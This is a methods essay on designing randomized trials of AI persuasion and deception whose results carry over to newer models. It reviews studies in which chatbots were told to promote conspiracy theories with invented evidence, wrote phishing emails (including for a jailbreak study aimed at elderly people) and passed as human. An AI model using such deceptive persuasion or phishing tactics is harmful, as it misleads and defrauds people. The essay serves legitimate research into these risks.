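# How to design randomized trials of AI persuasion and deception whose findings hold for later models

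## Why a trial of an AI system's effect on people goes out of date

A randomized trial of AI persuasion measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes what people think or do. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to either a chatbot instructed to argue for something or a comparison conversation, then compare the two groups. Trials of AI deception work the same way, except that the chatbot promotes a false claim and researchers measure whether people come to believe it. Most of the systems are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce their own.

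Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, which describes how experiments that randomize people's access to AI increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating it. Those decisions are about the systems people will use next year, but the evidence comes from systems they used last year, some of which are no longer available.

### A typical trial

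*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used a design that later studies have borrowed. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with statements about a political issue from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a set position, and then rated the same statements again. The chats lasted two to ten turns and averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group also gave ratings but had no persuasive conversation.

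The persuasive effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the two groups' average opinions at the end. In an invented example, both groups start at 49, the persuaded group finishes at 61 and the control group at 51. The persuaded group moved 12 points, but the effect is 10, because the control group moved 2 points without any persuasion, perhaps from thinking about the question twice.

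Some trials report only how much opinions changed from before the conversation to after it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that opinions shifted by 12.6 points among people who talked to a persuasive chatbot without a warning label. The study was testing the effect of labels, so every participant talked to the persuasive chatbot, and there was no unpersuaded group whose change could be subtracted from the 12.6 points.

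The control conversation also needs thought, because it may change the opinions being measured. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how chatbots influence users' views on policy proposals, control participants chatted with the AI about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned people's dealings with chatbots, and using one might have changed opinions on those. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the control group talked about autumn while others heard arguments against their own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. One conversation with these arguments moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and raised the share of people on the chatbot's side of a hypothetical vote by 21 percentage points, which is different from a 21-point shift on a 0 to 100 scale.

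Because participants are assigned at random to talk to the model or have a control conversation, the two groups are similar on average in everything else, including age, politics, stubbornness and exposure to that morning's news. This lets the trial show that the model caused a change in opinion, but only for the model tested. Let Y_i(m) be the opinion person i would report after talking to model m, and Y_i(0) the opinion the same person would report after the control conversation. The effect of m is the average of Y_i(m) − Y_i(0). Each participant has only one of these conversations, so the control group's average stands in for what the other group would have reported after the control conversation. If model m′ later replaces m, the trial contains no values of Y_i(m′), because nobody in either group talked to m′. Ten thousand more conversations with m would make the estimate for m more precise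 but would add no data on m′.

Even that estimate depends on m having only one version. The usual definition of a causal effect assumes that the treatment has no hidden versions, as Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. This assumption is hard to meet with AI systems.

### What sits behind a model's name

A chatbot is built in layers, and its provider can change each one separately. The first is initial training, in which the model learns to predict text and picks up most of its knowledge. Further training, called post-training, then shapes how the model converses, what it refuses and how it argues. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. Hackenburg and colleagues treated them as equal in scale and different only in post-training. The August 2024 version had a persuasive effect of 8.62 points, and the March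 2025 version had an effect of 11.76. If a trial had recorded the model only as "GPT-4o" and the provider had switched versions halfway through, the measured effect would have been an average of about 10.2 points, which is wrong for both versions.

The operator adds a system prompt to the trained model, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to argue with facts and evidence, the average effect was 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 when they told models only to be as persuasive as possible. Velez and colleagues used the system prompt to turn an ordinary assistant into a covert advocate for eight weeks.

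A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, most often for safety. The covert advocate had a filter for style. A second model judged whether each mention of basic income read naturally, and the platform deleted closing paragraphs that failed. Routing sends some requests to a different model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, cites Anthropic's report that requests to Claude Fable 5 that triggered its safeguards could go to another model, Opus 4.8. A participant in a trial of Fable 5 might therefore have spent the most contentious part of the conversation talking to Opus 4.8.

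Providers often offer snapshots, which are fixed and dated versions of a model, alongside a product name that covers several of them. Researchers often don't say which they used. Of the 40 empirical studies of generative AI that Iacono audited, only seven identified the model by a dated snapshot or something equally precise. The system behind a name can also change. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* that providers may silently update a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, or redirect requests for it elsewhere.

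### Validity, and validity over time

Methodologists group the ways a trial can mislead into four categories. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) takes these categories from a standard textbook by Shadish, Cook and Campbell and applies them to AI.

- Construct validity is the degree to which the treatment and the measurements match the ideas they stand for, such as "a persuasive AI" or "a changed mind".
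- Internal validity is the degree to which the treatment, and nothing else, produced the difference between the groups.
- External validity is the degree to which the effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes.
- Statistical conclusion validity is the degree to which the numbers are precise and sound enough to support the claim.

If a model changes during a trial, the treatment becomes ill-defined and people who joined at different times meet different systems, which damages construct and internal validity. A change after the trial damages only external validity, because the result remains true of the system that people talked to. The *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommend treating a single study as information about one configuration.

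In *Knowledge Decays* (2019), the political scientist Kevin Munger gives the name "temporal validity" to external validity where the target setting is in the future, which he notes is always the case. He starts from the standard method for carrying a result from one setting to another, in which researchers estimate the effect separately for each kind of person in the first setting, then average those effects using the mix of people in the second. The method requires that the settings differ only in characteristics the researchers measured, that every kind of person in the second setting also appears in the first, and that the treatment is the same in both.

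Time breaks the recipe, Munger argues, because the future contains characteristics that did not exist when the study ran. His example is censorship and protest. Studies from before the mid-2000s could not include smartphone ownership as a variable, and once smartphones spread, the old relation between censorship and a favourable press no longer held. No amount of older data would have revealed this. What remains is an argument that the new situation resembles the old one in the respects that matter, and Munger thinks theory is the best guide for making it. How badly a field suffers depends on how fast its subject changes compared with how fast researchers work. He later applied the point to a set of large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. One of them replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones in 2020, before Instagram's big shift towards algorithmic recommendation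 in 2021. By its publication in 2023 it was "already historical", Munger wrote in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*

Jang and colleagues think Munger is too pessimistic. They were answering a later version of the argument, which holds that applying a result to a target requires knowledge of the target, and that nobody has this knowledge when the target is in the future. They reply that all causal inference rests on assumptions, some of which are easy to accept. People trust a light switch without rerunning the experiment because the mechanism is familiar and stays the same. Much social change is also less mysterious than Munger's examples suggest, since people adapt to incentives that researchers can study. An estimate that soon goes out of date may still teach researchers something about how the effect arises.

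On AI persuasion, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would reject the inference that the next model will move opinion by 8.62 points just because GPT-4o did. A claim about mechanism, such as that models persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, is more likely to hold for later models. But researchers still have to test it on those models, which didn't exist when the data were collected.

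### Four things that change after a trial

The most obvious reason a trial goes out of date is that the model changes. Even models from the same period differ in how persuasive they are. In a separate survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, one conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.10, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

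Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. A provider may tighten a filter so that the model declines to argue for a candidate, or a legislature may require disclosure. Since 2 August 2026, for example, an EU rule has required chatbots to tell users they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested that kind of label in the week before the rule took effect, using the same chatbot throughout, and found that it made practically no difference. When they also disclosed the chatbot's persuasive aim and its instructions, the shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3. So a trial from before such a rule could overstate the effect by half or more, or not at all, depending on the rule's wording.

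People also change as they learn what chatbots are like and come to trust them or grow wary. Velez and colleagues had participants use their platform for four weeks before any persuasion began, and average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. That rise is small, but it took only a month, and the public has been using chatbots for years. Safeguards can weaken too, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their disclosure may have less effect as people get used to seeing it. If only the mix of people changes, researchers can reweight an old result, for instance by giving more weight to experienced users, but they need new data if experienced users themselves start to react differently.

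Changes in the control group are the easiest to overlook. A trial measures an effect as the difference between the treated group and the control group, so the effect can shrink or grow when the control group changes. In another invented example, people who talk to a campaign chatbot score 62 on support for a policy and the control group scores 50, an effect of 12. Two years later, the campaign has a better chatbot, and people who talk to it score 64. But the public has been asking everyday assistants about the same policy and has already heard the best arguments, so the control group now scores 57 and the effect is only 7. A reader who compared the two trials would wrongly conclude that AI had become less persuasive. Paskov and colleagues report a related difficulty in studies of whether AI helps people perform tasks. As AI tools spread through ordinary work, researchers find it harder to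 define "without AI" and to keep the control group from using the tools.

### Trial time and release time

Hackenburg and colleagues collected their data between 4 December 2024 and 12 May 2025 and posted the results that July. *Science* published the paper at the end of the year, when Science News covered it in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The study took about a year from first participant to journal publication, which is quick for social science.

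Developers can release several models in the time it takes to run one trial. Iacono lists seven launches in twelve weeks of spring and summer 2026: DeepSeek V4 Preview on 24 April, then Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6, and finally Kimi K3 and Grok 4.5 on 16 July. Developers launched four frontier models during a single laboratory trial by the research group Active Site. When Velez and colleagues enrolled the first participant in their eight-week experiment on 22 June 2026, a successor to one of their two models, DeepSeek V3.2, had already been in preview for two months.

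In the 40 studies Iacono examined, the newest model in each study was a median of 281 days old when the study appeared (395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints). Thirty-five of the 40 included a model family that already had a public successor, and only three clearly reran any of their tests on a successor. He chose the studies for variety, so these figures don't estimate rates for the whole field, but persuasion research seems to fit the pattern. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) reports that before June 2026, studies comparing AI with human persuaders had used only models from 2024 and 2025.

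Researchers can still test a superseded model until its provider retires it. After that, nobody can run it alongside a newer model to see how much has changed. Wolfrath and colleagues found that in 42% of 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical abstracts, the model had already been retired by publication or was due to be retired within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days. Retirement can come much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished its measurements on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the fifteen models it named were no longer available.

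Working faster helps with some questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their trial on a model from that family in the last six days of July and had a paper out by 13 August, five weeks after the release. They could work this quickly because each participant needed only one short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion lasts. They went back to participants a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. More money or automation could not have shortened that month, and the results of a trial that tests whether an effect lasts a year will be about a model at least a year old.

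## Trials whose findings changed when newer models were tested

A few research groups have repeated or extended their own trials after newer models came out, so we can check how well their first findings held. A changed result doesn't always come from the newer model, because researchers often also recruit different people, write better instructions for the model or measure something else the second time.

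### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In January 2026, three experiments with 2,724 Americans suggested that ordinary safeguards do little to stop a chatbot from spreading false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who answered between 25 and 75 then talked with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. The researchers used the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, the less persuasive of the two that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

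The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and the results were similar, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate arguments. It then failed to make the case for the theory in about 15% of conversations, often because the facts led it to argue against it, and it was less persuasive in the rest. Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then had a second conversation that corrected the false claims. In the first two experiments, these people ended up believing the theory less than when they started.

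In July, the researchers released a new version under a different title, adding a fourth experiment that brought the total to 3,996 people. In it, they tested four newer models with their normal safeguards and gave them the same permission to invent evidence that GPT-4o had in the first two experiments. The results below come from conversations where the researchers told the model to argue for the theory.

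| Model | Argued for the theory as instructed | False claims | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 declined outright to promote the theory it was given in 15.6% of conversations. In 62.5%, it argued against the theory, so people who talked to it came away believing the theory less.

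The simple average of the four changes is 11.6 points, almost exactly ordinary GPT-4o's result, but none of the four is close to that average. A reader who saw only the average would conclude that nothing had changed between the two generations.

A model's average effect depends on both how well it argues and how often it follows instructions. Suppose a model raises belief in a theory by 20 points when it argues for the theory and lowers it by 20 when it argues against. If it is told to promote the theory and does so 97% of the time, but argues against it the rest of the time, the average change is 0.97 × 20 − 0.03 × 20 = 18.8 points. If it follows the instruction only 21.4% of the time, the average change is −11.4 points, even though it argues just as well.

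Changed safeguards are the most likely cause of GPT-5.2's different behavior. All four models were at the frontier when the researchers tested them, and three followed instructions, so greater ability alone can't explain the difference. The January finding about safeguards held for three newer models and reversed for the fourth, so it is weak evidence about the next model from any of these developers.

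It is harder to say whether the other three models are more persuasive than GPT-4o, because the fourth experiment had no group that heard GPT-4o make the case. Claude's 23.2 points are about twice GPT-4o's 11.9, but the participants in the fourth experiment were younger and the models wrote about twice as much per conversation. The participants' average age was in the late forties, compared with 59 in the first two experiments. Google also upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro during data collection, so the Gemini figure may combine two models. None of the four experiments had a group without persuasion, so all these figures are changes from before the conversation to after it.

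The fourth experiment also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. The three compliant models had much less effect on this measure. The share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.05 with Gemini, and each increase could be due to chance. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by 23.9 points. The experiment measured only stated intentions because the researchers did not want anyone to publish conspiracy theories.

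One secondary finding is now unclear. In the January version, participants rated the AI that promoted conspiracy theories more favourably than the one that argued against them. The July version pools all four experiments and reports that the AI arguing against conspiracy theories was rated more favourably, by 0.23 standard deviations, but its discussion section still gives the original result.

### Deceiving people by email

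Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link, and spear phishing emails are tailored to the recipient. Researchers can study both safely by linking to an explanation of the experiment instead. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent 112 volunteers at a university an email about a Starbucks gift card. Between 30% and 44% clicked when GPT-4 had written the email, compared with 69% to 79% when people had written it following an established set of rules for phishing. The lower figure in each range counts everyone, and the higher one leaves out volunteers who showed no sign of activity, since they may never have checked their email.

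A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) no longer found this gap. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they tested 101 people. The click rate was 54% for emails from an automated system, 54% for an email written by human experts and 12% for an ordinary phishing email. They concluded that AI had caught up with experts and, by extending a straight line from the earlier result through this one, projected that it would soon overtake them.

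Better models probably account for some of the change, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the AI emails in 2024. But the two studies differed in other ways that also helped the AI. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote one email for everybody from a one-sentence request. In 2024, the system searched the web for information about each person and wrote to them individually, following instructions more than 2,000 characters long. The human experts still wrote a single email for their whole group. If everyone is counted in both years, the click rate rose from 30% to 54% for AI-written emails and fell from 69% to 54% for human-written ones. The fall in the human rate accounts for 15 of the 39 points by which the gap closed.

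The 2024 groups were also too small to show that the AI and the experts performed equally well. With about 25 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 28 points in favour of the experts to 28 points in favour of the AI. In addition, a formatting mistake made the link in 11 of the 24 human-written emails cover 25 more words than the researchers intended. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). If the mistake made people more likely to click, the experts' true rate was below the AI's, but these numbers are too small to show that it did.

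*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), published in a June 2026 journal issue, reports the same click rates from the 2024 experiment. A reader going by the publication date could mistake them for a new result.

Later studies have not settled whether AI-written phishing emails came to outperform human-written ones. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them clicked on at least one. The study had no human-written emails for comparison. The click counts were also too small to rank the models: eight from 91 emails for Meta's models, three from 83 for Grok, one from 22 for Claude, none from 40 for DeepSeek, and none from 33 for GPT.

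In the largest of these studies, AI again did worse than a human. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, worked with a German university that was training its 7,741 employees to spot phishing. Personalised emails written by AI had a click rate of 10.0%, compared with 24.2% for those written by an experienced researcher, who had the same kind of public information and spent seven minutes on each person. This does not mean that AI had become worse at phishing since 2024, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that run on a single graphics card, partly to protect the employees' privacy. They expect stronger models to do better. The university had also warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming.

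The one report that puts AI ahead of human experts comes from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training. *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives click rates for simulated attacks on Hoxhunt's users. The rate for AI-written attacks was 2.9% in 2023, 2.1% in November 2024 and 2.78% in March 2025. The rate for attacks written by the company's experts was 4.2%, 2.3% and 2.25% on the same dates. Hoxhunt describes this as a 55% improvement in AI relative to humans, but the AI rate was slightly lower in March 2025 than in 2023, and AI moved ahead because the rate for expert-written attacks had almost halved.

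Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) interprets the fall as a sign that users had become almost twice as good at spotting human-written attacks. This is plausible because they were all receiving Hoxhunt's training. If they had become equally good at resisting every kind of attack, the AI improved, because its rate held up while people grew harder to fool. If they had mainly learned to recognise the human experts' style, the AI may have gained an advantage just by writing differently. Hoxhunt also replaced single prompts to ChatGPT with a much more elaborate system after 2023, and it doesn't report randomly assigning users to the two kinds of attack.

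Together, these studies weaken the 2023 finding that AI does worse than human experts, but they don't establish that it now does better. The result depends on which model the researchers use, how much help they give it and how hard the human experts try.

### Passing as human

In a Turing test, a person chats by text and tries to tell whether the other party is human. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, ran a public version online and tried several sets of instructions for GPT-4. With the most successful set, people judged GPT-4 human in 49.7% of games, short of the 66% for real humans. People judged GPT-3.5 human in 20% of games, slightly less than the 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. A follow-up reported the result stated in its title, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024).

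*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) clearly reversed the earlier finding. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. With the same instructions, Llama 3.1 was chosen 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

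These percentages are not on the same scale as the 2023 ones, because a judge in the earlier test could call every partner human, while a judge in the later test had to pick one of two. A rough conversion is possible if we assume that a judge forms a separate opinion of each partner and picks at random when both seem human or both seem artificial. If p is the share of judges who would call the AI human on its own, and h is the share who would call the person human, then a judge in the later test picks the AI as the human with probability ½ + (p − h)/2.

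For GPT-4 this gives 0.5 + (0.497 − 0.66)/2, or about 42%. We can check the formula against ELIZA, because the program has not changed. The formula predicts a win rate of 28% for ELIZA, and the actual rate was 23%. That error of about five points is small compared with the difference between 42% and 73%, so the change of format probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The change most likely came from a more capable model, and partly from the instructions. GPT-4o served as a baseline in the 2025 test, without the humanlike persona, so its 21% win rate doesn't show how well it could have passed as human, even though it was far below GPT-4's result two years before. In 2023, participants who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the AI. If the public has learned in the same way since then, later models also had to fool more experienced judges.

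### When people no longer want to be in the control group

The best-documented case is about productivity rather than persuasion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran two trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced software developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random for each task whether they could use AI.

The first trial ran from February to June 2025 with 16 developers. They had expected AI to make them faster, as Fortune reported, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started a second trial that August with newer tools, testing ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

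METR thinks developers probably were faster with AI by early 2026, but it regards the new data as very weak evidence of how much faster. Both of the later intervals include no effect, so they don't establish that AI tools went from slowing developers down to speeding them up within months. More importantly, the trial was losing the people and tasks that would have shown the largest benefit.

Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they were not submitting some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting work that would take him 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI.

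An invented example shows how much a trial can understate the time AI saves when developers hold back some tasks. A developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI would shorten eight of them to 9.5 hours and the other two to two hours, cutting the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20%. If the developer holds back the two tasks that AI would help with most, the remaining eight take 80 hours without AI and 76 with it, so the trial measures a saving of 5%. The random assignment works, and 5% is correct for the tasks in the trial, but it is only a quarter of the saving across all ten tasks.

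The trial data give some support to this explanation. Before learning whether they could use AI, developers predicted how long each task would take with and without it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used those predictions to reanalyse the results and estimated a speedup of 6% across all tasks, but 12% on the tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially. If developers held back tasks like these, or ones they expected AI to shorten even more, the trial understated the benefit.

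Problems also arose after random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Surveys avoid some of these problems, but respondents may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 as it would otherwise have been, and twice as valuable in March 2026. The first date falls within the period when METR's own trial found that AI slowed developers down. The survey covered different people and asked about value rather than speed, but METR also doubts that the gains were as large as reported. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perception and measurement,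 gave the lowest estimates of any group.

The first finding still holds for the developers and tools of early 2025, but the second trial leaves it uncertain whether the finding holds for later tools. A persuasion trial could have the same problem if participants had to stop using chatbots for several weeks, since the heaviest users would be the least willing to join.

### A finding that has held so far

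In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues reported in 2025 that such conversations also reduce belief when people think they are talking to a human.

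Half the participants in the 2026 experiments heard arguments against their theory, so the experiments also repeated the main result with several more models. In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.1 points from a starting average of 55, or about 23%. Telling the model to be accurate made no detectable difference to the size of the fall. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced belief by 17.1 points, Grok 4 by 18.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 25.3. GPT-5.2 also reduced belief, even when it was instructed to increase it.

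Costello and colleagues also had to correct a scoring problem in these experiments. Participants rated an AI-written, one-sentence summary of their theory, but a small fraction of the summaries described the official account instead. Someone who became more sceptical of the conspiracy would have rated these summaries higher, so the researchers reversed those scores before calculating the effects.

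This finding may have lasted partly because it doesn't depend on getting past a safeguard. Even in the experiment that required accuracy, GPT-4o argued against the conspiracy theory in 99.5% of the conversations in which the researchers asked it to. Developers have little reason to train a model to refuse that request, but a later model may refuse a request to promote a false theory that an earlier model accepted.

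The direction of the effect has been steadier than its size, which ranged from about 12 to 25 points. As with the arguments in favour of conspiracy theories, the newer models had longer conversations and their participants were younger, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from the models. The later experiments also recruited people who were unsure about a theory, while the original study recruited believers. They measured belief on the day of the conversation, so they did not test whether the effect of newer models lasts for two months.

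The table groups the cases by the likeliest main cause of the change, though in most of them several things changed at once.

| Main cause | Case | What else changed | What happened to the first finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abler model | Passing as human: GPT-4, then GPT-4.5 | Instructions to the model and format of the test | Reversed |
| Changed safeguards | Promoting conspiracy theories: GPT-4o, then four newer models | Age of participants and length of conversations | Reversed for GPT-5.2, held for the other three |
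| Changed people | Software development: AI tools of early 2025, then late 2025 | Abler tools and lower pay | Left uncertain |
| Changed people | Simulated phishing by a training company, 2023 to 2025 | Abler models and a more elaborate AI system | Reversed, but without clear random assignment |
| Changed design | Phishing compared with human experts: GPT-4, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Abler model and a lower click rate for the experts | Weakened |
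| No change to explain | Arguing against conspiracy theories: GPT-4 Turbo, then five newer models | Participants unsure of a theory instead of believing it | Held in direction, varied in size |

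## Choosing what the trial should estimate and which models to include

Several of the findings that later changed were correct about the system tested but were mistakenly read as findings about chatbots in general. Researchers can prevent some of this confusion by writing down the trial's estimand, the exact quantity it sets out to estimate, before they recruit anyone. A complete estimand specifies the treatment, the comparison, the people, the outcome and when the outcome is measured.

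### What counts as the treatment

When the treatment is an AI system, researchers can define it in at least four ways, and each definition suits a different decision.

| Treatment | What the trial estimates | A decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | The effect of one dated version with fixed instructions | Whether a developer should release that version |
| A service as it changes | The average effect of whatever versions the provider supplies during the trial | Whether a school or employer should offer the product |
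| A class of models | The average effect of comparable models, and how much they differ | Whether a regulator should write one rule for all of them |
| A principle | The difference that one way of persuading makes, such as supplying many facts | What to monitor in models that don't exist yet |

Whether a number is correct depends on which of these it is meant to estimate. The average of 10.2 points from a trial that unknowingly mixed two versions of GPT-4o is wrong for both snapshots but correct for the service over those months. It will no longer be correct for the service once the mix of versions changes, so an estimate for a service is most useful to people who will make decisions about that service soon.

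Researchers estimate the effect of a principle by comparing two versions of the treatment that differ only in that principle. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to argue with facts and evidence increased their persuasive effect by 2.26 points, or 27%, compared with telling them only to be persuasive. This difference is a reason to expect that the next model will also be more persuasive with that instruction than without it, though it doesn't predict how persuasive that model will be.

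The estimated effect also depends on what the AI conversation is compared with. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that conversations in the same study were 41% to 52% more effective than a single written message, depending on the model. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points compared with no persuasion, a written message would move it by about 7, so the conversation's advantage over the message is about 3 points. A campaign considering replacing its leaflets with a chatbot needs the 3-point estimate, while a regulator worried about people who would otherwise have heard no argument needs the 10-point estimate.

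### Holding the principle fixed while the software changes

Researchers who study health apps faced the problem of short-lived treatments years before chatbots became persuasive. Medical trials usually keep the treatment fixed, which makes sense for a drug that will stay the same for decades. Mohr and colleagues (2015) argued in *Trials of Intervention Principles* that this makes much less sense for an app. An app that isn't updated keeps its bugs and falls behind what users expect, so by the time the results come out, the trial may have validated something nobody would use. If the researchers improve the app during the trial, they mislead everyone who builds on the work unless they report the changes, and reporting them will lead readers to ask what the trial tested.

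Their solution is to keep the principle constant while letting the software change. Before the trial, researchers write a principle statement that sets out which strategies the software uses, how it delivers them and what it aims to improve. Everything in the statement must stay the same, as must the main outcome. Researchers may change anything else, as long as the change doesn't introduce a competing strategy.

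Mohr and colleagues illustrate this with MyFitnessPal, a weight-loss app in which users set goals, log what they eat and get feedback. Adding a barcode scanner would be acceptable because it only makes logging easier. Adding social networking features probably would not be, because users might then lose weight through advice from friends or a sense of accountability to them.

A principle statement for a persuasion trial might say that the trial tests whether a chatbot that supplies many checkable facts changes opinions on public policy in a text conversation of up to ten turns. Researchers could then switch to a newer snapshot or speed up a slow interface, but they could not let the chatbot start using what it knows about each participant, because any increase in the effect might come from personalisation.

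How much detail to put in the statement is a matter of judgement. Listing every feature would again tie the trial to the specific model tested, but mentioning only "a persuasive conversation" would be too broad, because that also describes a human canvasser.

The approach is harder to apply to language models than to the apps it was designed for. Mohr and colleagues expected most changes during a trial to be small and infrequent, but a new snapshot of a model can differ all at once in tone, length, accuracy and how readily it argues. Researchers need to check that each version still delivers the principle, for example by counting the checkable claims in its conversations. They also need to analyse the versions separately as well as together, because pooling alone gives a single estimate for all of them.

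Mohr and colleagues consider withholding a principle from some participants the strongest test of it. In a persuasion trial, some people would talk to a snapshot instructed to supply facts, and others would talk to the same snapshot without that instruction. If the control group instead received no persuasion at all, the estimated effect of the facts would include the effects of everything else the model does well.

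### Predicting only the direction

Researchers who apply a tested model's effect size to an untested model must assume that the two have the same average effect. *External Validity* (2015), a paper on applying causal findings to new populations, treats predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with another as a special case of that problem. In practice, differences between treatments are harder to handle than differences between people, because researchers can reweight a trial to match a different mix of people but have no general way to reweight it towards a model that none of the participants used.

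Predicting only whether an untested model's effect will be positive or negative requires a weaker assumption, which is that the effect falls between the smallest and largest effects in the trial. Researchers include several deliberately different models to make this likely. If the assumption holds and every tested model has a positive effect, the untested model does too.

Requiring a clear result from every model is strict, because one noisy estimate would leave the question open. A more flexible approach is to test how many of the models have a positive effect. Researchers first calculate a p-value for each model, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had no effect. Suppose six models have p-values of 0.001, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.30. Researchers multiply the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, and never let an adjusted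 value fall below the one before it. The adjusted values are 0.006, 0.010, 0.016, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30. Five of them are below 0.05, so the trial supports a positive effect in at least five of the six models.

How well this method works depends on which models are chosen. A researcher who had tested only Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro would have wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would also raise belief in conspiracy theories. Testing the most popular models is therefore a poor way to cover the range of model behavior. A trial should include models that are likely to behave differently, such as one with strict safeguards and one with hardly any.

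### Why more people cannot make up for too few models

Psychologists have a similar problem with the materials they show to participants. In a memory experiment, the participants are a sample of the people who could have taken part, and the words on the list are a sample of the words the researchers could have chosen. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, call both random factors because the researchers want their conclusions to hold for other people and other words. The faces in a study of prejudice and the therapists in a trial of psychotherapy are random factors for the same reason.

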